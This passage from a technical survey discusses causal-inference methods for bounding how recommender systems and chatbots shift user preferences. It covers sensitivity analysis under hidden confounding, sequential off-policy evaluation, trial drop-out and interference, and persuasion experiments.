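The closest worked case concerns legislators who may have influenced each other, not users of an AI system. People who know each other often behave alike, because one influences the other or because similar people form ties. Ogburn (2017), in *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data*, gives the example of two students, Pat and Lee, who become friends because injuries forced both to give up running. Pat gains weight, and later Lee does too. The injuries explain both the friendship and the weight gain, even though it looks as if Pat influenced Lee. Adjusting for their starting weights would not help, because the injuries affected the two students at different speeds.

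In 2011 Cosma Shalizi and Andrew Thomas showed that restricting a study to people with ties can create a false appearance of influence. Because a tie depends on the hidden traits of both people, each person's behaviour in a tied pair carries information about the other's traits, even if neither affects the other. In the same year Tyler VanderWeele worked out how strong hidden similarity or a shared environment would have to be to explain away an apparent influence. *Sensitivity Bounds and Conservative Inference for Contagion under Latent Homophily* (Clark, 2026) takes up VanderWeele's strategy for a single network observed at two points in time.

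Clark's target is an effect among pairs of people who have a tie. It is the probability that one of them does something if the other's earlier behaviour had been "yes", divided by the probability if it had been "no". The tie and everything else in the network stay as they were. The observed ratio can differ from this because people whose contact said yes may have different hidden traits from people whose contact said no. Clark applies the bounding factor of Ding and VanderWeele once to each group:

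true ratio ≥ observed ratio / (factor for "yes" × factor for "no")

Each factor depends on how much the outcome varies with the hidden trait and how much that group's mix of traits differs from the mix among all connected pairs.

Clark applies the method to the US bank bailout of 2008. The House of Representatives rejected the bailout by 228 votes to 205 on 29 September and passed an amended version by 263 to 171 four days later. Fifty-eight members switched from no to yes, and only one switched the other way. Clark therefore studies members who first voted no, and counts two members as tied if they had previously sponsored a bill together that had fewer than ten cosponsors. This gives 6,043 pairs, each consisting of a member who first voted no and a tied colleague. After adjustment for both members' parties, members switched to yes 27.3% of the time when the colleague had first voted yes,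 compared with 23.7% when the colleague had first voted no. The ratio is 1.155, with a one-sided 95% lower limit of 1.039.

Clark uses party as a benchmark for how strong hidden similarity might be. Among members who first voted no, the chance of a later yes vote differed between the parties by a factor of 1.54 for those with a yes-voting colleague and 1.82 for the rest. The mix of parties in each group differed from the overall mix by a factor of about 1.3. The table shows what remains of the finding if a hidden trait, such as ideology within a party, were some fraction as strong as party.

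| Strength of the hidden trait | Combined factor | Lower bound on the true ratio | Bound after allowing for sampling error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.155 | 1.039 |
| A quarter of party's (mild) | 1.021 | 1.131 | 1.018 |
| Half of party's (moderate) | 1.071 | 1.079 | 0.971 |
| Equal to party's (strong) | 1.219 | 0.947 | 0.852 |

The finding survives mild hidden similarity but not moderate hidden similarity. By the same formula, it fails once the hidden trait is a little over a third as strong as party. At half of party's strength, hidden similarity could not produce the observed ratio alone, but together with sampling error, it could. Two less cautious ways of calculating the limit give values just above 1 at that strength. Clark considers a hidden trait as strong as party very unlikely but finds both the mild and moderate cases reasonable, so the evidence for influence is weak.

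Clark acknowledges a flaw in the benchmark. The formal guarantee requires the analyst to fix the factor without looking at the outcomes, but the party figures come from the same second vote as the outcomes. Earlier bills that went to two votes could have supplied independent figures. A platform could similarly measure how strongly its recorded features predicted both feeds and commitment in a previous month.

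Guarding against false findings also makes real influence harder to detect. In simulated networks where nobody influenced anyone but a hidden trait strongly affected behaviour, the unadjusted test wrongly found influence 32% of the time. Dividing by the bias factor reduced this to zero. But when influence was real and the hidden trait equally strong, the adjusted test found it only 2% of the time, compared with 68% when the trait had no effect on behaviour. Failing to establish a shift with this method is therefore poor evidence that there was none.

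Clark's result applies to ties that formed naturally. For the effect of putting any two members in contact, the lower limit is below 1 even with mild hidden similarity, and the analysis needs a further assumption that Clark considers implausible here. This second effect would be the relevant one for a platform that suggests new accounts to follow, because its suggestions create contacts that might never have formed otherwise. The bounds also assume that the hidden trait stays the same between the two votes. This is more plausible for a politician's ideology over four days than for a user's leanings over a month, particularly if the feed keeps adapting to them.

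## What changes when the system acts on the same user many times?

The calculations with Γ have so far treated a month on one feed as a single exposure. But a recommender chooses what to show at every visit, and a chatbot chooses what to say in every reply. A hidden user trait that only slightly affects each choice can strongly affect which sequence of choices a user receives.

### A lasting trait and ten exposures

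*Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with an example in which the system's choices have no effect. In a version adapted to a feed, half of all users have a lasting trait, such as an interest in politics that they have never shown on the platform. The system decides ten times whether to show each user a political item. Everyone with the trait ends up with a strong political preference and nobody else does, regardless of what they saw.

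Suppose the trait changes the odds of seeing a political item by a factor of 2 on each occasion, so Γ_R is 2. Users with the trait then see the item 59% of the time, and users without it 41% of the time. After T occasions, the chance of having seen it every time differs between the two kinds of user by a factor of

(59% / 41%)ᵀ = Γ_R^(T/2)

which is 32 when T is 10. Among users who saw the item every time, 32 out of 33 therefore have the trait, and the preference that comes with it. Among those who never saw it, only 1 in 33 does. A naive comparison gives 97% against 3%, an apparent effect of 94 percentage points, when the true effect is zero.

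| Occasions | Strong preference among users always shown the item | Strong preference among users never shown it | Apparent effect, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 41% | 17 |
| 2 | 67% | 33% | 33 |
| 5 | 85% | 15% | 70 |
| 10 | 97% | 3% | 94 |
| 20 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 99.8 |

Adding more users would not correct the error. The two feeds compared here are the most extreme possible, and the false effect would be smaller for feeds that differed less. Extreme sequences are also rare. Only about 25 of 10,000 users would see the item all ten times, so sampling error would be large too.

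### Limits that multiply

An analyst can cap the hidden trait's influence on each exposure and calculate a range, as for a single exposure. *Sensitivity models and bounds under sequential unmeasured confounding in longitudinal studies* (Tan, 2023) extends the marginal sensitivity model in this way, setting a separate limit for each period and allowing hidden factors to persist from one period to the next.

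In the simplest case, the recorded chance of one-sided content is 50% on every occasion and the log contains nothing else except the final outcome. Of the users who saw one-sided content every time, 40% became committed. With one exposure and a Γ of 2, each of these users gets a weight between 0.75 and 1.5. These limits multiply with each exposure, reaching 0.56 and 2.25 after two and 0.06 and 58 after ten. The table shows what share of all users might have become committed if everyone had seen one-sided content every time.

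| Exposures | Γ = 1.2 at each exposure | Γ = 2 at each exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% to 44% | 30% to 55% |
| 2 | 34% to 48% | 23% to 66% |
| 5 | 26% to 60% | 9% to 86% |
| 10 | 17% to 74% | 2% to 97% |
| 20 | 7% to 89% | 0.1% to 99.8% |

These ranges are sharp. With ten exposures, even a Γ of 1.2 gives a wider range than the 20% to 70% found for a single exposure with no limit on confounding.

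### Confounding at one known step

Namkoong and colleagues conclude that if hidden causes can affect every decision, one can almost always question the result. They therefore assume that hidden causes affect only one decision, at a known time. Their main example is sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An emergency physician told them that unrecorded conditions often influence whether a patient gets antibiotics on arrival. They assume that a trained team then follows protocols based on recorded vital signs and laboratory results.

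A simple lower bound divides every good result by Γ_R and multiplies every bad one by Γ_R. This is too pessimistic because it ignores the requirement that the weights average 1. Namkoong and colleagues enforce that requirement and find the worst case by fitting a regression that penalises errors in one direction Γ_R times as heavily as errors in the other. Their method also works when patients' records contain many continuous measurements.

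They tested both bounds in a sepsis simulator, on two policies that differ only in whether the patient gets antibiotics at the start. Giving antibiotics was truly better, and the simulated doctors' first decision was confounded with a Γ_R of 5. The breakdown point was 1.75 under the simple bound and 5.6 under the tighter one, so with the tighter bound the correct conclusion held even when allowing for as much confounding as the data contained. Beyond about ten steps, estimation became difficult even with this method, because too few patients had received the treatments that the new policy would choose.

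A platform might satisfy the assumption if it picked a new user's starting feed using an unlogged referral link and afterwards ranked items using only logged data. The user's hidden trait could last for years and influence every click, as long as it affected the platform's later choices only through logged behaviour. Engineers can check this against the ranking code. The assumption fails if the ranking system keeps using signals that the analyst does not have. It would fail for the split systems that Merkov and colleagues describe, where the analyst lacks such signals at every recommendation.

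### Hidden factors that are new each time

If confounding can occur at every step, another way to keep the range narrow is to assume a limit on how long each hidden factor lasts. *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Kallus and Zhou, 2020) does this for a long-run average in a process that runs forever.

One method gives each observed state s a weight w(s), the share of time users would spend in s under the new policy divided by the share they spend there under the old one. This avoids multiplying weights along a user's whole history. The weights must balance, meaning that the flow of users into each state under the new policy matches the share of time they would spend there. Computing these flows from the logs also requires the old policy's exposure probabilities, which are unknown but which Γ restricts to a range. The bounds are the lowest and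 highest long-run averages given by weights that balance under some set of probabilities Γ allows.

The resulting bounds are sharp, but finding them is a hard optimisation problem, and Kallus and Zhou's experiments used very small worlds. In one with two states, the old policy appeared to have a 50% chance of taking an action, but the actual chance was either 25% or 75% depending on a hidden factor, which corresponds to a Γ of 3. The range calculated with that Γ contained the true value in every version of the world they tried.

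Kallus and Zhou's method depends on a condition they call memoryless confounding. Among users in the same observed state, the mix of hidden factors must be the same under the old policy and the new one. This holds if the hidden factors are drawn afresh each period, regardless of what happened before. Without such a condition, they warn, the analyst may have to be "exponentially conservative", and infinitely conservative over an infinite horizon.

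They also list a fixed trait, such as socio-economic status, as meeting the condition. This seems wrong in general. If some users are permanently easier to persuade, a one-sided feed will convert more of them than a mixed feed. The share of persuadable people among committed users will then differ between the two feeds, which the condition forbids. Bruns-Smith (2022), in *Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain*, interprets the condition as requiring fresh draws and uses that interpretation to build a method for finite horizons.

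### A worst case for every step

The two-state chain used earlier to show how model errors grow can also illustrate Bruns-Smith's method. At each step, a neutral user becomes committed with probability 0.05 on the one-sided feed and 0.03 on the mixed one, and a committed user returns to neutral with probability 0.02. These are now the rates in the log, and the true rates may differ because of a hidden factor. Suppose also that the platform chooses a feed anew at each step, with a recorded chance of 50% for each, and that Γ is 2.

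The method begins by reweighting. Records of one-sided content contain too many occasions on which the hidden factor favoured such content. To correct for this, the analyst would multiply each record by

π(a | x) / π(a | x, u)

where π is the old policy's probability of showing item a, x is the user's recorded state and u is the hidden factor. If the chance of one-sided content was really 67% on some occasion, the record from that occasion gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.67 = 0.75. If it was really 33%, the weight is 1.5.

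The analyst does not know u, so the weights are unknown too. But u matters here only through the state that comes next, so one weight for each possible next state x′ is enough. This turns the search for the worst case at one step into a small linear program:

minimise Σ P̂(x′) w(x′) v(x′), subject to 0.75 ≤ w(x′) ≤ 1.5 and Σ P̂(x′) w(x′) = 1

Here P̂(x′) is how often x′ follows in the log, and v(x′) is the value of being in x′, including everything that happens afterwards. When a recorded probability π is not 50%, the weights lie between π + (1 − π)/Γ and Γ + π(1 − Γ). In the chain, minimising gives a true commitment rate on the one-sided feed of at least 0.05 × 0.75 = 0.0375, and maximising gives a rate of at most 0.05 × 1.5 = 0.075.

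To cover many steps, the analyst starts with the last one, calculates the worst-case value of each state, and uses those values as v when solving the step before. Repeating this back to the first step is called worst-case value iteration. The method relies on hidden factors being drawn fresh at each step. Because nothing hidden carries over, the current recorded state contains everything from the past that affects the future, and the worst case at one step doesn't restrict the worst case at the next.

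So far the calculation limits only how strongly the hidden factor affects exposure. A factor causes bias only if it also affects the next state, so Bruns-Smith adds a second parameter, Δ. Once the hidden factor is known, the odds of each transition may differ from the odds in the log by a factor of at most Δ. A third parameter, p, is how often the hidden factor is present. A result of Ding and VanderWeele implies that a hidden factor with only two values is enough to produce the worst case.

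With Δ = 2, the hidden factor could change the 5% commitment rate to anything from 2.6% to 9.5% on a given occasion. If the factor is present half the time, the true average rate lies between 4.4% and 6.1%, instead of between 3.75% and 7.5%. The table shows the committed shares after 20 steps.

| Assumption about the hidden factor | Committed, one-sided feed | Committed, mixed feed | Induced shift, points |
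|---|---|---|---|
| No confounding | 55% | 38% | 16 |
| Fresh each step, Γ = 2 | 42% to 71% | 28% to 53% | −11 to 42 |
| Fresh each step, Γ = 2 and Δ = 2 | 49% to 63% | 33% to 46% | 3 to 29 |

Without Δ, the conclusion that the one-sided feed increased commitment stops holding at a Γ of about 1.5. With Δ = 2, it still holds at a Γ of 2. For comparison, the range for 20 exposures with possibly lasting factors was 0.1% to 99.8%, although part of that width came from recording nothing between the first exposure and the last.

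Bruns-Smith expects specialists to set Δ from their knowledge of how the system works. That is reasonable when the process is well understood. To set Δ for preferences, however, they have to know how much hidden factors can change the way people's wants develop, and there is little independent evidence about this.

### How much does the assumption matter?

To measure how much dropping the assumption loosens the bounds, Bruns-Smith compared these bounds with those of Namkoong and colleagues, which allow hidden factors to last. The comparison used four standard test problems, none of them about preferences. Only the first step was confounded, because the older method allows confounding at only one step. The old policies' values in the table come from the paper's main experiments, which had a slightly different set-up.

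| Test problem | Value of the old policy | New policy if there is no confounding | Lower bound with fresh factors | Lower bound without that assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| Graph | −0.18 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.03 |
| Mountain car | −18.19 | −15.69 | −15.96 | −64.50 |
| Gridworld | −0.50 | −0.36 | −0.41 | −2.39 |

If we assume fresh factors, the lower bound shows that the new policy beats the old one in three of the four problems. Without that assumption, the bound shows this only in the graph problem, even though only one step was confounded.

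The gap does not isolate the assumption's effect, because the two methods use different sensitivity models. Bruns-Smith's newer method limits Γ, while the older one limits Γ_R, which grows roughly like the square of Γ. Each method received the true value of its own parameter. Giving both the same number favours the older method, whose bounds then improved in the toy and graph problems but remained unusable in the other two. Some of the gap may also come from Δ, an optional parameter in the newer method with no counterpart in the older one.

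Even with fresh factors, the range grows with the horizon. In a test of up to 200 steps, Bruns-Smith's lower bounds moved further from the unconfounded value as the horizon increased. In *Offline Policy Evaluation and Optimization under Confounding*, Kausik, Lu and colleagues (2022) quantify the growth for a total score over H steps, each worth between 0 and 1. When Γ is roughly 1 + ε, for small ε, two different worlds can produce identical data yet differ in total score by an amount proportional to εH. Three methods, including an adapted version of Bruns-Smith's, have errors that grow at most in proportion to εH², which is far slower than the exponential growth in the ten-exposure example.

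### Personality, politics and loneliness persist

The assumption of fresh factors will usually be false for preference shifts. Some hidden influences on a feed are short-lived, such as a news story that breaks that morning or a friend who borrows the phone. But those most likely to affect what someone comes to want, such as personality, political leaning and loneliness, do not change at random from one session to the next. Bruns-Smith calls the assumption unreasonable for many applications, especially medical ones, where socio-economic status or an undocumented chronic illness stays the same between visits.

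Suppose lonely people write longer messages late at night, a companion chatbot answers those messages more warmly, and an outside analyst has the replies but not the messages. Loneliness then affects both the replies and the user's growing attachment, day after day. The chatbot may also make the user more or less lonely, so the hidden factor can depend on the system's earlier actions. Kallus and Zhou explicitly exclude hidden factors of this kind.

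An analyst can at least test one consequence of the assumption. If hidden factors are fresh, a user's earlier history should not help predict the next exposure or state once the present recorded state is known. Alvarez and Ferrando (2026), in *Sharp Causal Bounds for Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, prove this for their version of the assumption. The ten-exposure example would fail the test, because a user who had seen the political item nine times in a row would have a 58% chance of seeing it again, compared with 50% for users in general.

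Adding more history to the recorded state might make the test easier to pass. A long record reveals much of a person's political leaning, so whatever remains hidden could be closer to independent from one step to the next. But the preference state itself comes from a choice model, and errors in that model may also make past behaviour predictive of future behaviour. A failed test would therefore not show whether persistent hidden traits or model errors were responsible.

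Users' lasting traits can bias a dynamics model's predictions even when a coin toss decides every exposure, which rules out confounding. Suppose half of all users are susceptible and become committed with probability 0.1 each time they see one-sided content, while the others never do, and nobody returns to neutral. After 20 one-sided items in a row, 44% of users would be committed. Suppose an analyst has unlimited data from a feed where a coin toss decided whether each item was one-sided, and fits a model that uses only the step number and whether a user is neutral or committed. The model would predict 54%. Susceptible users leave the neutral group more slowly on the coin-toss feed than on the one-sided feed, so the model overestimates how many of them remain to be converted.

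Kausik and colleagues prove that such errors can be extreme. In their example, the true total score grows in proportion to the number of steps H, while a standard method's estimate grows no faster than the logarithm of H, even with infinite data and unconfounded choices. A model that uses each user's whole history, as Carroll and colleagues' network does, could avoid the error in the coin-toss example, because a user who is still neutral after many one-sided items is probably not susceptible. Bruns-Smith points out that reweighting whole histories also remains valid when exposure does not depend on the trait. But in the coin-toss example, only about one user in a million would have seen 20 one-sided items in a row.

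### Sharper bounds, same assumption

Methods have improved since 2022, mainly by removing unnecessary width and handling sampling error better. Bennett, Kallus and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Evaluation in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, limit the ratio between each true transition probability and the one in the data to between 1/Λ and Λ. The worst-case value of the next state then has a simple form:

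(1/Λ) × average value + (1 − 1/Λ) × average value in the worst 1/(1 + Λ) of cases

With Λ = 2, this is half the ordinary average plus half the average of the worst third. The bounds are sharp for any number of actions, which matters because a recommender chooses among many items. Some earlier bounds were sharp only for two actions. The estimator makes the best possible use of large samples and allows ordinary confidence intervals. If the analyst estimates some of its components badly, the bounds may be wider than necessary but remain valid.

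Lasting traits remain a difficulty. Bennett and colleagues state that their method, like the earlier ones it builds on, assumes hidden factors are drawn independently at each step, and they cite Namkoong and colleagues for what happens when that assumption fails. Hess, Frauen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, derive sharp bounds under the marginal sensitivity model and use them to choose the policy with the best worst case. Their formula replaces an unstable search used in earlier work, but it covers only a single decision and so doesn't address what persists between decisions.

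Alvarez and Ferrando do not limit the strength of hidden factors. They require only that each factor act within one step. They fill in the unobserved outcomes at each step with every possible value, then combine the steps by working backwards, and they prove that the resulting bounds are sharp. In the two-state chain, however, the share committed after 20 steps on the one-sided feed could be anything from 5% to 98%, so limiting the duration of hidden factors without limiting their strength narrows the range very little. They also say that their model is not meant for lasting characteristics such as chronic frailty.

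### Recovering a fixed trait from long records

A trait that never changes affects a user's whole record, so Kausik and colleagues use the record to infer it. Their method groups users whose states change in similar ways, estimates the new policy's value in each group, and averages the results weighted by group size. With enough data and under the right conditions, this gives a single correct value instead of a range. They tested it in the sepsis simulator on 60-step records with each patient's diabetes status hidden, and it clearly outperformed methods that ignored the hidden trait.

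A longer record makes it much easier to infer the trait accurately. In the ten-exposure example, an analyst could guess that users who saw the political item more than half the time have the trait. That guess would be wrong for about 30% of users after ten occasions, but for only about 4% after a hundred.

*Robust Counterfactual Policy Optimisation via Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2026) adapts sensitivity analysis to a hidden factor that stays fixed throughout a record. It addresses what might have happened in one observed history under a different policy, which is close to what a user who suspects manipulation would want to know.

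The conditions for sorting users into groups are hard to meet when studying preferences. The analyst must specify how many groups there are, and the groups must differ noticeably in situations that all of them encounter regularly. The trait that defines the groups must stay fixed, which may be roughly true of personality over a year but is doubtful for loneliness. Records must also be long enough that a user's starting point stops mattering. If a feed permanently locks people into a preference, their later records contain few further changes that could help the analyst identify who was susceptible.

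## Which additional data narrow the range?

Random assignment narrows the range most, because the analyst no longer needs Γ or any other limit on the strength of hidden causes. But trials still leave some uncertainty, because people drop out, influence one another, and keep using the system after the trial ends.

### People who leave the experiment

Suppose 5,000 users are randomly assigned to a one-sided feed and 5,000 to a mixed feed. After a month, 80% of the one-sided group are still taking part, and 40% of those are committed. In the mixed group, 90% are still taking part, and 20% of those are committed. The preferences of the 1,500 users who left are unknown at that point.

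Worst-case bounds allow any outcome for the users who dropped out. Of everyone assigned to the one-sided feed, 32% stayed and became committed and another 20% left, so the true share who became committed is between 32% and 52%. For the mixed feed, it is between 18% and 28%. The effect is at least 32 − 28 = 4 points and at most 52 − 18 = 34 points. This range is 30 points wide, the sum of the two drop-out rates (20% and 10%), compared with 100 points for a log without random assignment. With drop-out rates of 30% and 20%, the range would run from −8 to 42 points and include zero.

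A method the economist David Lee published in 2009 estimates the effect only for people who would stay whichever feed they got. Applied here, it assumes that anyone who would stay on the one-sided feed would also stay on the mixed one. The 4,000 people left on the one-sided feed would therefore all stay on either feed, but the 4,500 left on the mixed feed include about 500 who would have quit the one-sided one. The analyst can't tell which 500, so Lee's method removes 500 people and considers the two extreme cases. Of the 4,500, 900 are committed users. If all 500 people removed were committed, 400 of the remaining 4,000 are committed, or 10%. If none were, the share is 900 out of 4,000, or 22.5%. The effect is therefore between 17.5 and 30 points.

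The assumption fails if the mixed feed drives away partisans while the one-sided feed drives away people who dislike politics. Without the assumption, as few as 70% of users might stay whichever feed they got, and the range for them is 6 to 46 points. Lee's method also doesn't bound the effect on people who would leave, some of whom may leave because they dislike what the feed is doing to them.

Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, ran a trial with a more typical drop-out rate. For five days, people discussed their relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day. One version knew nothing about them, another received summaries of their earlier conversations, and a third received a profile based on a survey. Of the 1,107 people who completed the first session, 999 completed all five, a drop-out rate of 9.75%. If the rate was the same for each version, the worst-case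 range for the difference between two versions on a seven-point scale on the final day is about 1.2 points wide. Except on a check that people noticed the personalisation, the versions differed by 0.4 points or less on such scales, so the worst-case range for any of these differences would include zero.

The drop-out rates did not differ significantly between the versions. Under Lee's assumption, equal rates would mean nobody to trim and no bias from drop-out. Without that assumption, equal numbers of quite different people may have left each version. The published rate also omits about 40 people who started the first session but didn't finish it. Including them raises the rate to about 13%.

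### People who influence one another

In a trial that gives each feed to half of a platform's users, people on the mixed feed may still read posts by friends on the one-sided one. Suppose a user's chance of becoming committed is 10%, plus 20 points if the user's own feed is one-sided, plus up to 20 points in proportion to the share of friends with one-sided feeds. If half of everyone's friends are on each feed, 40% of users on the one-sided feed become committed, compared with 20% on the mixed feed, so the trial's estimate of the effect is 20 points. But if the platform gave everyone the one-sided feed, 50% would become committed, compared with 10% if everyone got the mixed one, so the platform-wide effect is 40 points.

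Friends' one-sided posts might instead put people off. Suppose the chance starts at 30%, rises by 20 points if the user's own feed is one-sided, and falls by up to 20 points as more of their friends' feeds become one-sided. The trial results are again 40% and 20%, but the platform-wide effect is zero.

An analyst can turn this uncertainty into a range by assuming a limit on how strong the influence is. If switching the other half of a user's friends would change the chance of commitment by at most 5 points, the platform-wide effect lies between 10 and 30 points. A platform could learn more by randomising whole cities or groups of friends, or by varying the share of one-sided feeds from place to place. Conversations with a chatbot are private, which probably leaves less room for such influence, although users may repeat what it told them.

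### Effects beyond the length of the trial

A one-month trial doesn't measure outcomes in the second month, when the effect may fade or grow. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that 36% to 42% of the immediate effect on people's opinions remained a month after they talked to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, reports a chatbot experiment that reduced polarisation by 20 percentage points, an effect that persisted for one month. Most feeds continue for longer than a month, but if people stopped seeing this one and its 20-point shift faded at the rate found for GPT-4o, 7 or 8 points would remain a month later.

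Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested longer exposure directly in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them then had a single, openly persuasive conversation. The covert persuasion moved opinion by 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy, while the open conversation moved it by 21. In standard deviations of people's attitudes, the effects were 0.034 and 0.36.

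Someone who knew only the result for the open conversation, and assumed that effects add up, would have predicted a huge shift after eight weeks, while someone who knew only the covert result might have concluded that chatbots can hardly persuade anyone. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of covertness, because the two treatments also differed in length and in how much the topic came up. The open conversation came at the end, so its effect probably had less time to fade.

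Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the political risk, because a chatbot cannot force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. That seems right for an assistant that people use mainly for other things, but it is less clear for a companion chatbot whose users want to talk about their beliefs.

A platform needs outcomes from a year of exposure to narrow the range for that period. It could get them by keeping a small random group on the baseline policy for the year, instead of moving everyone to the new policy as soon as a trial ends.

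### What does a chatbot experiment estimate?

A feed experiment can fix in advance what each group sees, but in a chatbot experiment the users help write the conversation. Fresh and Shin (2026), in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, imagine a study that instructs a chatbot to be uncivil. A therapist calms it down and has a fairly polite conversation, while an internet troll insults it and the exchange escalates. Both users are in the same group, but who they are shapes their conversations and may also affect the attitudes the study measures.

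Suppose half of the people assigned to a partisan chatbot get into a heated argument with it, and 50% of those who argue end up committed, compared with 30% of the others. The experiment estimates the effect of being assigned to the partisan chatbot by comparing the 40% of the whole group who end up committed with the share in the control group. The 20-point gap between people who argued and people who didn't is not an estimate of the effect of arguing, because those who argued may have had stronger opinions to begin with.

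Fresh and Shin therefore separate several effects that such a study might be about.

| Effect of | Example | What is needed to estimate it |
|---|---|---|
| The opening message | The chatbot starts by praising one party | Random assignment of the opening message |
| The policy | Its instructions tell it to favour one party throughout | Random assignment of the policy |
| One later message | It disputes a user's claim in its fifth reply | Random choice of that reply given the conversation so far, or further assumptions |
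| The conversation that took place | The user and the chatbot have a heated argument | Further assumptions, even if the policy was random |

An induced shift, as defined at the start, is the effect of a policy, so an estimate for a single message can't replace it. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a fixed message written by an AI. The effect also depends on the people in the trial, because the same chatbot would reply differently to different users. If the economic policy in the eight-week experiment had come up for only a quarter of users, and only they could be influenced, an average effect of 1 point across all users would mean an average of 4 points among that quarter.

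Even when a trial randomises the policy, it can be hard to tell which part of the policy mattered. In the trial by Akbulut and colleagues, people whose chatbot could draw on earlier conversations were less willing to act on its advice than the control group, by 0.34 points on a seven-point scale. This difference appeared in the first session, when there were no earlier conversations. The researchers suggest that the chatbot's instructions on how to personalise, which the control version did not have, may have caused it. The comparison therefore estimates the combined effect of the memory and the instructions.

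### Logging what the system could have shown

Outside researchers can rarely run trials on a platform, but many AI systems already choose at random. A chatbot, for example, samples each reply from many possible ones. Susan Athey, Guido Imbens and Zoe Ji use this randomness in *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms*. They propose logging an item the system could have shown, along with its relative probability. Researchers don't need to know how the user would have reacted to that item.

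Suppose the platform considered two candidate feeds for each of the 10,000 users and tossed a coin to choose between them.

| Feed shown | Feed considered but not shown | Users | Committed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided | One-sided | 2,500 | 45% |
| One-sided | Mixed | 2,500 | 35% |
| Mixed | One-sided | 2,500 | 30% |
| Mixed | Mixed | 2,500 | 10% |

Overall, 40% of the people who saw the one-sided feed became committed and 20% of those who saw the mixed one, as before. But for the 5,000 users who could have got either feed, only the coin toss decided which. Among them,

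effect = (share committed when the one-sided feed was shown and the mixed one was not) − (share committed when the mixed feed was shown and the one-sided one was not)

which is 35 − 30 = 5 points. Hidden traits may have determined which pair of feeds the platform considered for each person, but they could not affect the coin toss.

The unseen feeds also provide evidence of the confounding. Among people who saw the one-sided feed, commitment was 10 points higher if the alternative was one-sided too. The unseen alternative cannot have changed their preferences, so the platform's choice of candidates must be related to commitment. Athey and colleagues propose this kind of comparison as a test for selection. In their example with loan applications, adjusting for recorded preferences did not remove the bias from a hidden trait, but comparing people within the same pair of candidates did.

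The log still contains no comparison for the 5,000 users whose two candidates were alike. If their missing outcomes can take any value, the average effect on all 10,000 users lies between −14 and 36 points. This range is half as wide as the range of −40 to 60 without the extra logging, and it requires no assumption about the strength of hidden causes.

When the two items are not equally likely, the analyst weights each user by the inverse of the probability of being shown the item they saw. If the platform did not log these probabilities, the analyst can sometimes estimate them by rerunning the system. Suppose a chatbot's reply was warm. The analyst generates new replies to the same prompt until five are warm. If this takes 20 runs, the weight is 20 / 5 = 4. Weights calculated this way are provably correct on average, whereas estimating the probability from a fixed number of runs and inverting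 it tends to give a weight that is too large.

The reruns must use the same model version, prompt and sampling settings as the original. This is feasible for many chatbots, but companies often update their recommenders so quickly that a later rerun would test a different system. The analyst can check the match by comparing the reruns with the original replies: where 30% of the reruns are warm, about 30% of the original replies should have been warm too.

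The method estimates something narrower than a trial does, namely the average effect of showing a certain kind of content as the system actually produces it, along with anything else that tends to accompany it. If warm replies are also longer, the estimate includes the effect of their length. Athey and colleagues also recommend leaving out users for whom the system almost always makes the same choice, because they provide almost no comparison. But these may be the most heavily targeted users, and a regulator might be most worried about them.

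The method doesn't identify the long-run effect of a whole policy either. It compares two items at one moment, after which the system carries on as usual. Adding up the effects of a thousand replies would not give the effect of the policy that produced them, because each reply can change which replies come next and how the user responds. Platforms would also struggle to measure a user's preference state after every reply.

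### Sudden changes in traffic

An outside event can sometimes partly substitute for random assignment. Sharma, Hofman and Watts (2015), in *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data*, looked for products on Amazon that suddenly got many more visitors while direct traffic to the products recommended beside them stayed the same. If 1,000 extra visitors to one book produce 30 extra clicks on a recommended book, the recommendation caused about 3 clicks per 100 visitors.

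A study of nine months of browsing by 2.1 million people found over 4,000 products that had a sudden rush of visitors. At least 75% of the clicks on recommendations for these products would probably have turned into visits anyway, for example through a search. Counting clicks would therefore have overstated the recommender's effect at least fourfold. The figure is more than ten years old and covers traffic to product pages, so it doesn't estimate how much today's recommenders change what people want. A similar study of preferences would need a lasting measure of what visitors came to want, and its result might apply only to the kind of people who arrive in a sudden rush.

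### Bots that stand in for users

Outsiders can also send automated accounts to a platform and record what it shows them. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, gave such accounts the viewing histories of real people. They chose 125 histories from the browsing records of 87,988 Americans, covering October 2021 to December 2022. Thirty-two histories came from people who watched mostly centrist news and 93 from people who watched far-right channels. The researchers included more heavy far-right viewers than a random sample would because such viewers are rare.

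For each history, four bots first watched the same 60 videos, so YouTube had the same information about all of them. One bot then watched the next 60 videos in the real person's history. The other three followed recommendations: one always took the top video in the sidebar, one picked at random from the sidebar, and one picked at random from the homepage. Repeating the procedure produced 1,304 sequences of 120 videos each.

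The bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos, on average, than the bots that copied real people. The gap was small for centrist histories and largest for those with the most far-right content. In a second experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to moderate videos. Far-right recommendations almost disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos, but lingered on the homepage, especially after a longer far-right history.

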